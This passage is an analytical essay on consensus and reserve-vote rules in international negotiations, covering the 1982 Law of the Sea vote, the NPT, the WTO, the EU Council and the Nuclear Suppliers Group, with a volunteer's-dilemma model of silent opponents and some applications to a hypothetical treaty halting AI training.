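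The delegates adopted the rules by consensus on the day of the deadline, a date recorded in a later edition of the rules (United Nations, 1981). Vignes (1975), in *Will the Third Conference on the Law of the Sea Work According ...*, recalls that a few days earlier meetings had been cancelled and *Le Monde* had reported that the conference had adjourned indefinitely. The climate talks, by contrast, had to adopt their rules by consensus, with no option to vote if that failed, and have never done so.

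The gentleman's agreement, under which states were to make an effort to reach consensus, became an appendix to the rules. Israel's delegation argued that it had no legislative function and was just the forerunner of rule 37, which put it into practice. That rule sets out what has to happen before states can vote.

### Rule 37, step by step

1. When a question of substance first comes up for a vote, the president may postpone the vote for up to ten calendar days, and must do so if at least 15 delegations ask. This can happen only once for each question.
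2. The conference may postpone the vote for a further fixed period, by a simple majority of those voting.
3. During any postponement the president tries to bring about general agreement, and reports to the conference before the time runs out.
4. The conference decides whether all efforts at agreement have been exhausted. A yes requires two-thirds of those present and voting, and the two-thirds must include a majority of all the states taking part in the session.
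5. If the answer is no, delegations can ask again after five days, or sooner in the last two weeks of a session.
6. If the answer is yes, voting can start two working days after the president announces it.

Adopting the treaty took the same majority as step 4, so any coalition big enough to win the final vote could also declare that the search for agreement was over. Rule 37 gave a minority more time and a president obliged to work on its behalf, but it did not give the minority a veto.

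Vignes describes the first vote on a question as "protected" by the preliminary finding and the postponements. The secretariat's draft rules also provided for indicative votes, or straw polls, to show the size of each majority. The United States wanted to keep them, but Chile did not. The conference dropped them, so delegates bargained for years without an official count.

### One text, one package

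The conference began with many competing proposals but, unusually, no draft treaty. In 1975 it asked the chairs of its three main committees to write one text each. The chairs had no instructions on substance and could pick from the proposals or write something new. They presented the result, the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), that May at the end of a session in Geneva.

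Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, defines a single negotiating text as one with a single draft article for each issue instead of a set of alternatives. Governments have not agreed to the text and are not bound by it, but it draws them away from their opening positions. It also makes it harder for a government to get something different, because only those who want to change the text have to find allies, whereas with rival proposals every side has to find supporters.

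The conference strengthened this effect after 1977, when the president and the committee chairs, known as the Collegium, merged the drafts into one document. They agreed to change the text only if a proposal had widespread and substantial support. A government that disliked an article had to show that many others disliked it too, and the Collegium judged whether it had.

The treaty was also a package that states would accept or reject as a whole. Article 309 barred them from exempting themselves from parts of it unless another article allowed this. According to a footnote in the draft, Article 309 rested on the assumption that states would adopt the treaty by consensus.

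### April 1982

By August 1980 the treaty was nearly finished. Early in 1981 the new Reagan administration reopened the chapter on deep-sea mining, known as Part XI, and the conference waited a year for the United States to settle its position. The developing countries could probably have outvoted the United States at any time that year.

On 7 April 1982 Tommy Koh of Singapore, who had become president after Amerasinghe's death, announced the timetable in the United Nations' *Statement by the President of the Conference at the 167th plenary meeting* (1982). Delegations could submit formal amendments until 6 p.m. on 13 April. Koh would postpone the votes on them for eight days, and by 23 April the conference would decide whether efforts to reach agreement were exhausted. He hoped the conference would adopt the treaty by consensus on 30 April.

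The secretariat received 30 amendments. The American delegate, Leigh Ratiner, introduced the most ambitious set on 15 April on behalf of several industrialised countries, as the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982) records. These countries wanted guaranteed seats on the mining authority's Council for its main contributors, and a power for groups of states with special interests to block some decisions. They also objected to letting a future review conference rewrite the mining rules, with changes that would bind every party once two-thirds had ratified them. Ratiner could not see why two-thirds of the parties should be able to change the system without the consent of governments whose consent the conference had sought for years.

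Norway presented milder proposals on behalf of 11 developed countries that hoped to mediate. It warned that the American proposals, and the Group of 77's reluctance to negotiate on them, had produced a serious impasse. On 21 April the two sides finally went through the American concerns one by one, in a meeting that ended at midnight.

Koh presented his report on 23 April and proposed that the conference declare its efforts exhausted. The United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) records the exchange that followed. The Group of 77 and the Soviet bloc agreed with Koh. Ratiner said that efforts had not been exhausted, since delegations had been negotiating until quite recently. West Germany's delegate said that he could not take part in any consensus on the matter. Japan and Britain had doubts but would not block the decision. Koh then said that, if he heard no objection, he would take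 it that all efforts had been exhausted, and the record states that "it was so decided."

So the conference decided by consensus that consensus had failed, even though two governments had said it had not. By the UN Legal Counsel's later standard, West Germany's refusal to join the consensus had probably prevented it. But if either government had insisted, Koh could have called a vote, which the Group of 77 and the Soviet bloc would have won easily. When a chair can call a vote and expect it to pass, an objection is little threat to him, so the objector gains little by pressing it.

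Ratiner also pointed out that rule 37 required two *working* days' notice, so a vote on Monday 26 April would come too soon. Koh replied that the Collegium had already fixed the date, so Saturday and Sunday would count as working days.

At noon on the Monday, Koh appealed to sponsors to drop their amendments, because a divisive one might pass and wreck the package. The United Nations' *175th Plenary meeting* (1982) records the conditions they set. The United States and Norway would not press for votes if the others did not. Zaire attached that condition to one of its amendments, and Iraq would withdraw if everyone dropped a different set of amendments. The Soviet Union complained that none of the amendments it cared about had been withdrawn yet. The meeting lasted 45 minutes. By the evening, only Spain and Turkey were still insisting on votes.

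| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, on the duties of ships and aircraft in straits | 21 | 55 | 60 | Rejected |
| Spain, on the laws that states may make for straits | 60 | 29 | 51 | Rejected |
| Turkey, to delete Article 309 | 18 | 100 | 26 | Rejected |
| The whole treaty, 30 April | 130 | 4 | 17 | Adopted |

The second Spanish amendment, which would have changed one expression in Article 42, shows how the required majority worked. Sixty states voted for it, 29 voted against and 51 abstained. The United Nations' *176th Plenary meeting* (1982) records only that the amendment did not receive the required majority, although the yes votes were just over two-thirds of the 89 votes cast for or against. If 157 states were taking part, it also needed yes votes from a majority of them, or at least 79, so the abstentions were enough to defeat it.

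Koh thought his work was done, but he spent the next two days in further talks, which he described on 29 April in the United Nations' *Report of the President to the Conference* (1982). The Group of 77 won a second mining site for the Enterprise, the treaty's planned international mining company. The Soviet Union complained that it had to sign the treaty before its enterprise could register an early claim, whereas a Western consortium needed only one of its members' governments to sign. Koh admitted the complaint had merit in principle but thought a different concession made up for it.

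He then asked the developing countries for what he openly called unilateral concessions to the United States and other industrialised countries. One raised the majority needed to change the mining rules at the review conference from two-thirds to three-quarters. He wrote that the Law of the Sea conference would make concessions to win American support, but only up to a limit.

On 30 April, Álvaro de Soto of Peru told the conference that the Group of 77 would accept these concessions provided the treaty passed by consensus. He asked whether anyone had objected to consensus. Koh read a letter from the head of the American delegation requesting a recorded vote by roll call, according to the United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982). De Soto asked for an adjournment so that his group could confer. Later that day the treaty passed by 130 votes to 4.

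### What the vote achieved

Koh told Multinational Monitor that he was "both surprised and disappointed" by the American decision (*Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N*, 1982). The magazine added that the hard line had disturbed some of the mining companies it was meant to help.

Of the four opponents, only the United States complained mainly about mining. Turkey and Venezuela wanted to be able to opt out of parts of the treaty, and Israel objected to the status given to national liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization. The abstentions were more worrying for the treaty's supporters. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's report lists the Soviet Union and eight of its allies among the abstainers, along with Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The conference had named eight Western-aligned countries whose companies could register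 early mining claims. Only two of them, Canada and Japan, voted for the treaty.

The concessions Koh had obtained to secure a consensus stayed in the text even though no consensus was reached. Turkey's objection to Article 309 was fair for the same reason. The article's ban on opting out assumed a consensus, but it remained unchanged after the vote.

In December 1982, 117 states signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but the United States did not. That September it had concluded a separate seabed agreement with three Western states. The United Nations records that another group of states condemned this agreement at the conference as a violation of the new convention. Over the following decade the convention slowly gained the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries, while the countries expected to finance deep-sea mining stayed out.

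In July 1994, months before the convention came into force, the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with 7 abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote Part XI. The agreement dropped the production limits and the duty to transfer technology. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Council if it joined, and it let a majority within any of the Council's main interest groups block a decision taken by vote. It also set aside the provisions under which a review conference could impose new mining rules on states that had not accepted them. The industrialised countries therefore got much of what the majority had refused them in 1982, and most then joined the convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

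A defender of the vote can point to the rest of the convention, outside Part XI. States generally judge one another's conduct at sea by the convention, even when they are not parties to it, as the United Nations' anniversary article notes. The United States accepts most of the rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law. If the conference had kept waiting for Washington, the whole agreement might have collapsed, since governments were already passing their own mining laws. The vote secured the parts of the treaty that states could apply without American help, but it could not make a mining system work without the countries that had the capital and technology.

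### Conciliation when a vote is not available

The convention provides for mediation, but not a vote, on the three questions that the Seabed Authority's Council must decide by consensus. If a member would formally object, the president of the Council chairs a conciliation committee that looks for a text everyone can accept. Like the postponements in rule 37, this gives an objector a short period in which others are responsible for trying to satisfy it.

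If the committee fails, however, the proposal cannot go to a vote. The 1994 agreement kept this rule, but for most other questions of substance it introduced a version of the gentleman's agreement, in which the Council votes only after exhausting efforts to reach consensus.

One of the three questions is whether to adopt rules for mining. In April 1982 Ratiner warned that the draft convention could "effectively impose a moratorium" on seabed resources, because nobody would be allowed to mine them until the rules existed. If the rules need consensus, any Council member can prolong that moratorium by objecting.

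The 1994 agreement limits this power with a deadline. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway, though governments disagree about whether it must also approve one. Nauru made such a request in 2021. The Council had not finished the rules when the two years ran out in July 2023, and many governments now want a pause or a moratorium on mining.

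A halt on AI training could have the same structure. If a treaty banned training above a certain level until members had adopted safety standards by consensus, each member could extend the halt by rejecting the standards, without having to oppose lifting it. A two-year deadline like the one Nauru used would remove much of that power. I expect drafters would argue more about the deadline than about the definition of consensus.

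### Reserve votes in arms control

The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where the parties meet roughly every five years to examine how the treaty is working, use a shorter version of rule 37. If a question of substance comes to a vote, the president postpones the vote for 48 hours and tries to reach agreement. After that, the conference may decide by the same majority as the Law of the Sea conference, which is two-thirds of those voting and a majority of those taking part.

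No review conference has ever voted to adopt a decision after the 48 hours. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a final document over its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone rejected one over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Both times, the other states could probably have won a two-thirds vote. They let the documents fail because final documents contain requests to the nuclear powers, and outvoting those powers would not have made them comply.

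The conference of 1995 came closest to voting. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its parties had to decide by a majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Canada signed up more than a hundred of the 178 parties as sponsors of an indefinite extension. The president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then negotiated a set of accompanying commitments on disarmament. The conference adopted the extension without a vote and recorded in the decision that a majority supported it. Several governments that disliked an indefinite extension kept quiet because they knew they would lose a vote.

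When one body cannot reach consensus, negotiators sometimes take the text to another that can vote. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and India, one of the 44, has not.

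The Arms Trade Treaty also went to a vote after consensus failed. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at the conference in 2013, but the General Assembly adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, which could come from any states, and it entered into force at the end of 2014.

The conference that wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 could adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Supporters of a ban had chosen this rule because consensus would have given opponents a reason to attend and block the treaty. No nuclear-armed state attended. The treaty was adopted with 122 votes in favour. The Netherlands, which had asked for the vote, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise the weapons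 over time, which does not require the consent of the states that have them.

### The WTO's unused vote

On paper, the WTO can vote when consensus fails on an ordinary decision. Article IX:1 gives each member one vote, and a majority of the votes cast is enough.

World Trade Organization members used their power to vote in 1995, when they admitted Ecuador by postal ballot. That November they agreed to seek consensus first on new members and on waivers from the rules, and they have hardly voted since. In October 2020 the United States alone refused to accept Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala as director-general. The appointment procedure allowed a vote as a last resort, and she would almost certainly have won it. The other members waited instead, and appointed her by consensus in February 2021, ten days after the Biden administration dropped the objection.

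They had good reasons to wait, because a director-general whom the largest economy had voted against would have had trouble doing the job. Over the longer term, regular voting would let governments with a modest share of world trade outvote those with most of it, since most members are small traders. The large traders might then ignore the decisions or leave. Nearly every government can also think of a subject on which it would be outvoted.

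The investment facilitation agreement that India blocked shows the limits of reviving the vote. Its supporters, about three-quarters of the membership, could have won an ordinary vote, but they cannot use the one in Article IX:1 because members can add such agreements only by consensus. They would need to persuade the objectors, find another legal route, or apply the agreement among themselves outside the WTO's rulebook.

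| Body | What must come first | Can members vote? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea conference | Postponement, a report, a finding that efforts are exhausted | Yes | Treaty adopted by vote in 1982 |
| Seabed Council, mining rules | Conciliation | No | Deadline of July 2023 missed |
| NPT review conferences | 48 hours | Yes | No decision adopted by vote |
| Arms Trade Treaty conference | Nothing | Not there, but the General Assembly could | Adopted by the Assembly in 2013 |
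| WTO, ordinary decisions | Failure to reach consensus | Yes | Almost never used since 1995 |
| WTO, adding an agreement for some members | Nothing | No | Investment agreement blocked |

### Does the threat of a vote produce agreement?

The usual argument for keeping a vote in reserve is that nobody has to use it. An objector who expects to lose a vote will settle for a concession, and a majority that would rather not vote will offer one.

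The best evidence from the Law of the Sea conference that the prospect of a vote can produce consensus is how delegates adopted the rules of procedure. They failed to agree on the rules in December 1973, but adopted them by consensus on the last possible day once they faced a deadline after which a simple majority vote would decide. Similarly, on 26 April 1982, sponsors who had argued for their amendments for weeks withdrew them within hours when the alternative was a vote, partly because they feared what other sponsors' amendments might do.

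In August 1974, while delegates were discussing where to meet next, the president, Amerasinghe, said that the host country must be able to supply electronic voting equipment. Vignes, writing after the second session, was puzzled by the remark and suggested that it might be a hint about the choice of city. He had already noted that in its 1973 session the General Assembly used methods that involve no count 115 times, against 53 recorded votes, and asked whether electronic voting systems had been necessary at all. I also read the remark as a reminder that the equipment would be in the room whether or not anybody used it.

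Buzan gives more weight to how the negotiations were run. He calls the conference "a major international experiment in decision making by consensus" and pays close attention to the single texts, the informal groups and the chairs, above all the president. He distinguishes these active consensus procedures from a simpler kind he calls passive consensus, for which he thinks the rules of procedure may be a useful model. On this view, a threat to vote can hurry governments towards an agreement only if somebody has drafted one they can accept. The events of 1982 support him. When the deadline came, delegates had a nearly complete treaty, most of it the work of the chairs.

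The United States is a counterexample. It received late concessions and knew it would lose a vote, but it still asked for one. In a body with no vote in reserve, its objection would have blocked the treaty. Here, the United States put its opposition on record and the conference still adopted the treaty.

The threat to call a vote failed for two reasons that apply elsewhere. The United States would lose little by staying out of the treaty, since it had its own mining law and allies willing to cooperate. It also didn't have to consent to get the concessions, because the Group of 77 left them in the text after the consensus had collapsed. A threat to vote works on a government that would be worse off under the voted text than under the negotiated one. Opponents of an indefinite NPT extension were in that position in 1995, so they had good reason to settle. The treaty was going to be extended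 indefinitely either way, and by not forcing a vote they helped to get the disarmament commitments as well.

The majority also has to be willing to carry out its threat to vote. At the WTO and the NPT review conferences it usually isn't, and objectors know this. Koh's timetable was convincing because he kept to it, even declaring a Sunday a working day.

These cases don't prove that reserve votes cause agreement. The governments that accept one may already expect to agree, and nobody can know how the 1982 session would have ended under a pure consensus rule. The cases do suggest what a reserve vote would change if states were deciding whether to lift a halt on AI training. Under pure consensus, a cautious government could keep the halt in place for as long as it kept objecting. With a vote in reserve and a majority that wanted to resume, that government could expect to be outvoted within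 weeks. Its best course would be to agree early in exchange for concessions, such as inspections or a lower limit on computing power, and to make sure that the others would lose something if they later removed them.

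## Why opponents stay silent

A government that dislikes a text has to weigh the harm from the decision (*b*) against the harm from objecting (*c*), which it suffers whether or not the objection works. If *p* is the chance that its own objection would change the result, objecting is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If the decision would do a government 10 units of harm and objecting would do it 4, it should object only if it thinks its objection has more than a 40 per cent chance of changing the result.

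Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but they help distinguish reasons for silence that look the same from outside. A quiet opponent may think that the decision does little harm, that the consequences of objecting would be too serious, or that an objection would be useless.

Opponents stay silent partly because objecting isolates them. The trade lawyers Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, write that a lone opponent comes under pressure that "only robust, big Members can sustain" for long. Other governments can also retaliate by cooperating less in later negotiations. An objector may lose favours too. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, argues that small states with institutional power at the International Monetary Fund accept the great powers' dominance in return for influence over their own loans.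 A small state that objected too often would put that influence at risk.

### Krick's case against the veto

Krick argues that the prospect of a vote, unequal power and social norms all weaken a member's veto over consensus decisions. Many scholars of consensus assume, by contrast, that any member can block a decision by objecting.

The prospect of a vote affects *p*, because an objection can't block a decision if the objector is then outvoted. In June 2014 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, threatened to force a vote in the European Council on Jean-Claude Juncker's nomination as president of the European Commission. The treaty required only a qualified majority. The vote was held, only Viktor Orbán joined Cameron in opposing Juncker, and the nomination went through. Krick concludes that no member has an effective veto in such a body, though objecting may still help a leader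 politically at home.

Unequal power affects *c*. Krick cites Urfalino's observation that members of a consensus body can veto only against their equals or weaker members. Krick adds an exception from the political scientist Johan Olsen, who noted that "social hermits" can also object because they don't much care what the group thinks of them.

Norms discourage objections more strongly the later they come. Each member that accepts a proposal makes it harder for the next to reject it, and the chair usually asks for objections only after members have run out of arguments. A delegate who objects then, without a new argument, seems to be breaking the rules. Krick expects diplomats to be less attached to the group than experts or activists are, and more concerned with the consequences for their own state.

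Krick's article is a theoretical argument that draws on other people's case studies, and it has no count of how often members wanted to object but stayed silent. The argument about voting is the strongest, since it follows from the rules, but it fails in bodies like the WTO, where the majority is unwilling to vote.

### Where nobody will call a vote

Krick acknowledges this limit in a footnote, accepting that a veto does exist at the WTO, although some members can use it more easily than others. The same should apply to NATO and to most decisions in the climate talks. A lone objector there can expect *p* to be close to 1, unless the chair declares the decision adopted despite the objection.

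WTO members do use the veto. The United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body. Van den Bossche reports that in April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, made the 86th proposal to start the appointments, and the United States blocked it again. The United States also once blocked a meeting's agenda, which stopped Venezuela from obtaining a panel to examine American trade restrictions. Ehlermann and Ehring recall that the United States alone held up a decision on access to medicines from December 2002 until August 2003. Some delegations presented it as a matter of life and death for thousands of people in Africa, but none of them asked for a vote.

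Norms of restraint evidently don't stop a large economy that wants to block a decision. These cases also fit Krick's point about unequal power, but they can't prove it, because no one records which small states wanted to object but didn't dare.

In 2024 the African, Caribbean and Pacific governments defended the existing practice because, they said, it protects the "smallest, poorest and most vulnerable" members. If small states could never risk objecting, they would have little reason to defend it. They may be able to object because they often do so as a group, so no single country takes the blame.

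### Hidden opponents in the Council of the EU

The most direct evidence of silent opposition comes from the Council of the EU. *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak, 2011) drew on 45 semi-structured interviews from spring 2006 to winter 2008 with people who took part in the Council's work. At that time, many EU laws needed a qualified majority of about 72 per cent of the governments' weighted votes. Yet since the Council began publishing its votes in 1993, roughly 80 per cent of the decisions it could have taken by that majority had met no recorded opposition.

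The people Novak interviewed said that the Presidency works out privately whether it has a qualified majority and stops negotiating as soon as it does, rather than continuing until every government is satisfied. Governments that still object keep quiet.

Opponents have a tactical reason to be vague during negotiations. A government that promises its support early gets no more concessions, because the Presidency already has its vote. One that refuses outright may also get nothing, because the Presidency will look for votes elsewhere. So delegates keep their positions unclear in the full meeting and bargain with the Presidency in private. The Presidency avoids a formal vote because it might expose a fragile majority, and because delegates forced to vote might retaliate when another country holds the Presidency.

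By the time ministers register their votes for publication, they know the law will pass. Most governments on the losing side then vote with the majority, and some instruct their delegations not to publicise a defeat. At home, a recorded no looks like a failed negotiation and gives the minister's political opponents something to use against them. It also makes it awkward to steer the same law through the national parliament later. The Commission and the Presidency may hold it against the country in the next negotiation.

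Publishing the votes was meant to make ministers more accountable, but according to Novak, it gave them another reason to hide their defeats. A member of the Council's secretariat said that broadcasting sessions on the internet deterred those on the losing side from voting no, and the real bargaining moved to the lunch break.

The interviews explain well why opponents stayed silent, but they don't show how often this happened. Some of the 80 per cent must have been decisions that nobody opposed. The published results cover only laws that passed, so they leave out proposals that opponents defeated. Recorded votes can also exaggerate opposition. Ministers sometimes voted against environmental laws to look more ambitious, knowing that the laws would pass anyway, and a minister might even claim to have opposed a law that he had supported.

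The Council is also only a limited guide to consensus elsewhere. The ministers in Novak's study mostly kept quiet because they had already lost, so an objection would have changed nothing. A government that keeps quiet at NATO or the WTO gives up a real chance to stop the decision, so it needs a stronger reason for its silence. It also worries that objecting will make it look obstructive, whereas the ministers worried about looking defeated.

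### Power in the GATT, the WTO and the IMF

Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how consensus worked in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When governments bargain by the rules, each can refuse a deal that harms it, so the results benefit everyone and are fairly balanced. When they bargain on the basis of power, large economies use pressure from outside the rules, which invisibly gives them more weight in the process. Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds by following the rules but used power to close them, the stage that produces binding law. He calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because it combines formal equality with unequal influence.

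The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 shows how this can silence opponents. The United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that rejected the package would have lost the guaranteed access to their markets that the old agreement gave it. Refusing would therefore no longer keep the old arrangement in place, which is usually the purpose of a veto.

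The evidence for Steinberg's account is mixed. In a draft paper, *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) points out that only one of the two closings Steinberg studied fits his account well. The Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, seems to have followed the rules and to have better reflected developing countries' wishes. Results alone also can't show why a weaker country gave in. It may have been afraid to object, or thought a lopsided agreement was still better than none.

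Gould suggests that politicians also like consensus for its secrecy. Without a vote, they can support a bargain abroad and complain about it at home. Gould coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations. Consensus was a primary rule in 27 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60 per cent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated probability of consensus rises from 22 per cent for the least democratic group of founders to 65 per cent for the most democratic.

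That fits the secrecy explanation, since democratic leaders have more to fear from voters. But western European regional organisations, whose members are mostly democracies, were less likely to use consensus. American membership made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that powerful states impose the rule. Gould's data describe organisations' rules, so they can't show whether any particular government kept quiet.

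Gould also briefly discusses the IMF's Executive Board. Its members have very different numbers of votes, and its chair looks for a "sense of the meeting", which is a position that members with enough votes to win would support. A director with 2 per cent of the votes therefore can't block a decision alone, even though the Board describes its method as consensus. Silence on the Board may be closer to silence in the Council of the EU than to silence at NATO.

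The Board's records contain more dissent than the lack of votes suggests. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Breen analysed 34,162 statements from 2,510 of the Fund's regular reviews of countries' economies between 1997 and 2019. Directors objected more often when a country's policies departed from those of the G7, and they concentrated their objections on large economies. They seldom objected over structural reforms. Angin measured the Board's discontent by using language-processing software on about 50,000 pages of minutes that more than 80 people had labelled.

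Minutes record only what people say, so they don't show when a director expected to lose and kept quiet. The more effectively pressure silences opponents, the less evidence of it researchers can find. Interviewers can ask officials directly about their silence, but the officials have to remember their motives and be willing to admit that they gave in.

### Hiding behind one objector

If several governments oppose a text and one objection can block it, each would rather that another government objected. When one does, the others get the result they wanted without facing the consequences of objecting. Ehlermann and Ehring suspect that some WTO members "hide behind a lacking consensus" when they would not openly vote no.

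Opponents' silence can mislead the majority. If only one government objects, the majority may assume that all the others agree and offer that government a concession. If it accepts, a second opponent may have to come forward, and the bargaining starts again. The majority can therefore infer only the minimum number of opponents from the number of objectors.

Staying silent is also risky for opponents, because each may wait for another to object until it is too late. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) described a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, but each is tempted to leave it to somebody else. If all do so, they all lose. Diekmann connected the game with the psychologists Darley and Latané's work on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. His article is about social traps in general, so applying it to consensus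 is an extrapolation.

Suppose *k* governments oppose a text, where *k* is at least 2. Each loses *b* if the text passes. One objection stops it, but each government that objects loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do, roughly as in a silence procedure.

No choice is always best. If another government objects, keeping quiet costs nothing. If none does, keeping quiet costs *b*. The symmetric solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which every opponent keeps quiet with the same probability *q* and none could do better by changing its behaviour. For that to hold, the two options must cost the same on average:

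1. Objecting costs *c* for certain.
2. Keeping quiet costs *b* if the other *k* − 1 opponents also keep quiet, which happens with probability *q*^(*k*−1).
3. Setting the two equal gives *c* = *b* × *q*^(*k*−1), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*k*−1)).
4. The text passes if all *k* keep quiet. The probability of that is *q*^*k*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*k*/(*k*−1)).

If objecting harms an opponent a quarter as much as the decision would, *c*/*b* is 0.25. With two opponents, each keeps quiet 25 per cent of the time, and both do so about 6 per cent of the time (0.25²). With five, each keeps quiet about 71 per cent of the time (*q* is the fourth root of 0.25), and all five do so about 18 per cent of the time.

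| Opponents | Chance that each objects | Average number of objections | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4 | 21% |

In this model, a text with ten opponents is more than three times as likely to pass as one with two. As the number of opponents grows, the chance that nobody objects rises towards a limit of *c*/*b*, here 25 per cent. Each opponent still loses *c* on average, the same as if it had always objected.

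The game has other equilibria, in which one government always objects and the rest keep quiet. Real governments can talk to one another first, so opponents can agree on one of these and stop the text every time. But this works only while the chosen government is willing to object. If it changes its position after an election or accepts a concession on the last day, the others may not have time to find a replacement.

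Opponents can also share the burden of objecting by doing it together, as Belgium, France and Germany did at NATO in 2003. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a burden that falls steeply as more members volunteer. If the burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to act than a smaller one.

### What happens in experiments

Experiments support only part of the prediction. In early ones, including Diekmann's own from 1986, people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but more often than the theory implies. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game only once, in groups of 3 to about 100, with two levels of cost. The higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. Individual willingness to volunteer also didn't fall steadily as groups grew, although the mixed equilibrium requires that it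 should.

This matters because the warning about many opponents depends on how quickly each one's willingness to object falls as their number grows. In the table, each of ten opponents objects 14 per cent of the time. If each objected 30 per cent of the time, all ten would stay silent only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), and the text would be less likely to pass than with two opponents who followed the theory.

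Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, suggests why theory and behaviour might differ. If people dislike not knowing the odds that others will act, the chance that somebody volunteers may fall at first as a group grows, but somebody is certain to volunteer in larger groups. Some members of these larger groups always volunteer and others never do, as experimenters have also observed. Governments may divide in the same way. If a habitual objector was among a proposal's opponents, they would rarely all keep quiet.

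We therefore cannot conclude from the theory or the experiments that more opponents will usually mean more silence among governments. But they do show that having many opponents does not guarantee that one of them will speak.

### The case for making objections costly

Ehlermann and Ehring worry about the opposite problem, that objecting at the WTO is too easy. A member that blocks consensus often causes only a delay and another round of talks, so it can object over something minor or to gain leverage. They want members to block only in defence of important interests. One way to encourage this is to make a vote a real possibility. Another is to apply an existing rule that committees must refer their deadlocks to the General Council, where objections hidden in technical discussions would be more visible.

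This works poorly when objecting hurts some governments more than others, and the harm does vary with power, as Ehlermann and Ehring themselves say. If it were equal, governments would keep quiet about trivial losses and still object to serious ones. But suppose a small state would lose 10 from a decision and 12 from objecting, while a large state would lose 2 from another decision and 1 from objecting. The small state keeps quiet about a serious harm, and the large one blocks a decision over a minor harm. Raising both states' loss from objecting by 2 would stop the large state's veto, but it would make the small state even less able to object.

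A better filter would deter weak objections more than strong ones. In 2024 China suggested that a WTO member blocking consensus should give clear and convincing reasons and keep negotiating, with a special consultation process if an overwhelming majority supported the blocked proposal. Giving reasons is easy for a government with a good case, but may embarrass one whose real motive is an unrelated grievance.

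Opponents of lifting a halt on AI training would presumably fear much greater harm than in most diplomatic disputes. If objecting did each of them only a twentieth as much harm, the model predicts about a 2 per cent chance that five opponents would all keep quiet. But a leading AI power that wanted to resume training could make objecting more harmful, for instance by threatening to withhold chips or military protection. Once a government expects to lose more by objecting than by letting the halt end, the model predicts that it will keep quiet however many others agree with it. Ten governments that each stood to lose 10 units from the decision would all let it pass if each would lose 12 by objecting, although together they would lose 100 and a single objection would have blocked it.

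## Restrictions that states lifted or kept by consensus

When states decide by consensus, a single objection can keep a restriction in place if they must agree to lift it, or make it expire if they must agree to renew it. Governments have faced both situations, in decisions about nuclear exports to India, seeds engineered to be sterile, and customs duties on downloads.

### Nuclear exports to India

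India tested a nuclear device in 1974, although it had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary body that coordinates its members' export rules. In 1992 the NSG adopted a rule barring most nuclear exports to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons facilities closed, so the rule cut it off from almost all nuclear trade.

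In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. To do so, they needed an exemption from the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Under the group's guidelines, changes need "unanimous consent", but in practice the group decides by consensus.

At a first meeting on 21–22 August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland said the exemption would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, almost half the members proposed about 50 amendments between them, and the United States included some of these in a revised draft.

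When the NSG met again in Vienna on 4 September, the six still wanted two changes, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested another weapon, and they wanted members not to sell India technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. India rejected both changes and demanded a "clean" exemption.

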